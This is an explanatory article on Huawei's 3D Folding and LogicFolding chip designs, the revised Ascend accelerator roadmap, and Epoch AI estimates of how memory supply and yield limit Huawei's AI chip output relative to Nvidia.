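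The argument also assumes that each millimetre of edge carries a fixed amount of data, but new generations of memory and packaging keep raising that amount. The argument is weaker for power, because large chips usually draw current through solder balls spread across their whole underside. Tingbo He is probably thinking of the voltage regulators around the package, which have to send hundreds of amperes sideways to the die.

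### How 3D Folding differs from LogicFolding

Huawei's proposed solution is "3D Folding", which moves these connections from the edge to the surface. Tingbo He describes three changes:

- Memory is bonded directly to the logic die, with connections across its whole face.
- Power enters from the back, with voltage regulators built into the stack.
- Optical links replace the electrical ones along the edge.

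If all of these work, doubling the length of the die's sides also quadruples its memory bandwidth, power supply and communication. Optical links fit the idea least well, because Huawei's current ones sit near the package, not on the die.

LogicFolding divides a logic circuit between tiers to shorten the wires inside it. 3D Folding can keep the logic whole on one tier and the memory whole on another, as long as enough connections join them. A chip could use either method alone. Epoch AI notes that stacking logic on logic would worsen the shortage at the edge. Two full tiers have twice the computing capacity of one but the same perimeter, so each calculation gets half as much data. An AI chip that used LogicFolding would therefore benefit more from 3D Folding than a planar chip would.

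Bonding memory to logic would put the memory directly against a hot processor and require the logic and memory makers to design their chips together. Tingbo He says the whole industry has yet to settle how the two kinds of company would divide the profits.

Huawei combines these plans with two ways of linking many accelerators. Unified Bus is a single communication protocol. Tingbo He says it cuts the time to reach another chip's memory from tens of microseconds to about 0.1 microseconds. Hi-ONE is an optical module placed close to the processor. Each module carries 7.2 terabits per second, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026).

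Tingbo He projects that "hardware integration" for AI systems will grow more than 100-fold from 2026 to 2035, or about 67% a year. She doesn't define the term, so outsiders can't check the projection.

### The Ascend roadmap after September 2026

Huawei revised its accelerator schedule at the Huawei Connect conference on 17 September. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and its sister chip, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. The table's figures for the 950DT come from Epoch AI, and those for the later chips come from 芯智讯's *昇腾960芯片将提前至明年一季度发布 性能翻倍提升* (2026). Computing capacity is for 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

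| Chip | Planned for | Computing capacity | Memory | TFLOPS per GB | LogicFolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 6.9 | No |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 6.9 | No |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 12.5 | No |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 384 GB | 18.8 | No |
| Ascend 990 | About 2030 | Not given | Not given | First Ascend to use it |

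The Ascend 990 is the first accelerator that Huawei plans to fold. Huawei has not published the chip's computing capacity or memory, and the September announcements did not change its planned date. Huawei promised one new generation a year, and the 980 is due in 2029, which is consistent with a 990 in about 2030.

Tingbo He writes that until about 2030 the Ascend line will rely on chiplets, 2.5D packages and ordinary 3D stacking. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) credits τ scaling with getting the Ascend chips ready early. That doesn't mean the Ascend 960 has folded logic, because τ scaling includes packaging and communication between chips as well as folding.

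In a study published before the conference, Epoch AI expected most near-term gains to come from packaging. It estimates that moving from N+3 to N+4 would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei needs larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

### Why the accelerators come later

Yield is the clearest reason. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would work. If the factory bonds two untested dies, both must work:

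phone chip: 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49%

large AI chip: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%

This probably exaggerates the problem. Huawei already divides the Ascend 950's logic into two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and by the same calculation about 12% of folded pairs of that size would work. An accelerator also contains many identical computing units, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip.

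Power is a second obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend chip hundreds. A 600-watt accelerator running at 0.8 volts would draw 750 amperes, and the current for the upper tier would have to pass through the lower one. Unlike a phone, a data centre can cool its chips with liquid, but an accelerator may run at full load for weeks.

An accelerator also has much more logic for the design software to handle, and that software is still immature for phone chips. An accelerator's repeated units make this easier, since engineers can fold one unit and copy it. Phone chips sell in the tens of millions, so Huawei's suppliers get practice making them before they attempt larger dies.

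### How much could folding add to Huawei's AI output?

Folding won't add to Huawei's AI output before the Ascend 990, and until then memory is the tighter limit. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and export controls prevent Huawei from buying it legally from the leading foreign makers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and that Huawei will use up its share in 2026. The main domestic supplier, CXMT, is still increasing production.

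Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the same computing capacity on paper as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. One starting point for these estimates is Huawei's 2025 production, which Epoch AI puts at 800,000 chips. 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) cites a similar figure of 812,000 from the research firm IDC.

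With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having 11 times as much usable memory and 9 times as much computing capacity per gigabyte. In 2026, those multiples are 73 and 2.7. Huawei's memory supply therefore becomes less of a problem over time, while the weakness of its chips becomes more of one.

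The earlier launch of the Ascend 960DT does little to change this. The chip has twice the computing capacity of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so a fixed supply of memory supports the same total computing capacity with either chip. The 970 and 980 would help more, because they have more computing capacity per gigabyte of memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that supply was still short in September, when Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand.

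In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as many wafers of high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. If folding raised each chip's computing capacity by 54%, matching the density gain of the first folded Kirin, the total would be 18 to 28 million. A full second tier of computing circuits could at most double the original 12 to 18 million, to 24 to 36 million.

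Those are upper limits for 2030, since the 990 would be new that year and most of Huawei's output would still be older chips. Folded chips also need more logic wafers, and Epoch AI warns that pairing more computing with each gigabyte could make SMIC's production the next bottleneck. The extra logic would add little speed for programs limited by memory bandwidth. 3D Folding could help those programs by giving each gigabyte a faster connection, but it would not increase the number of memory wafers.

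Nvidia may also stack its chips sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. If both dies hold dense logic, Feynman would have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as an unfolded Ascend on N+4.
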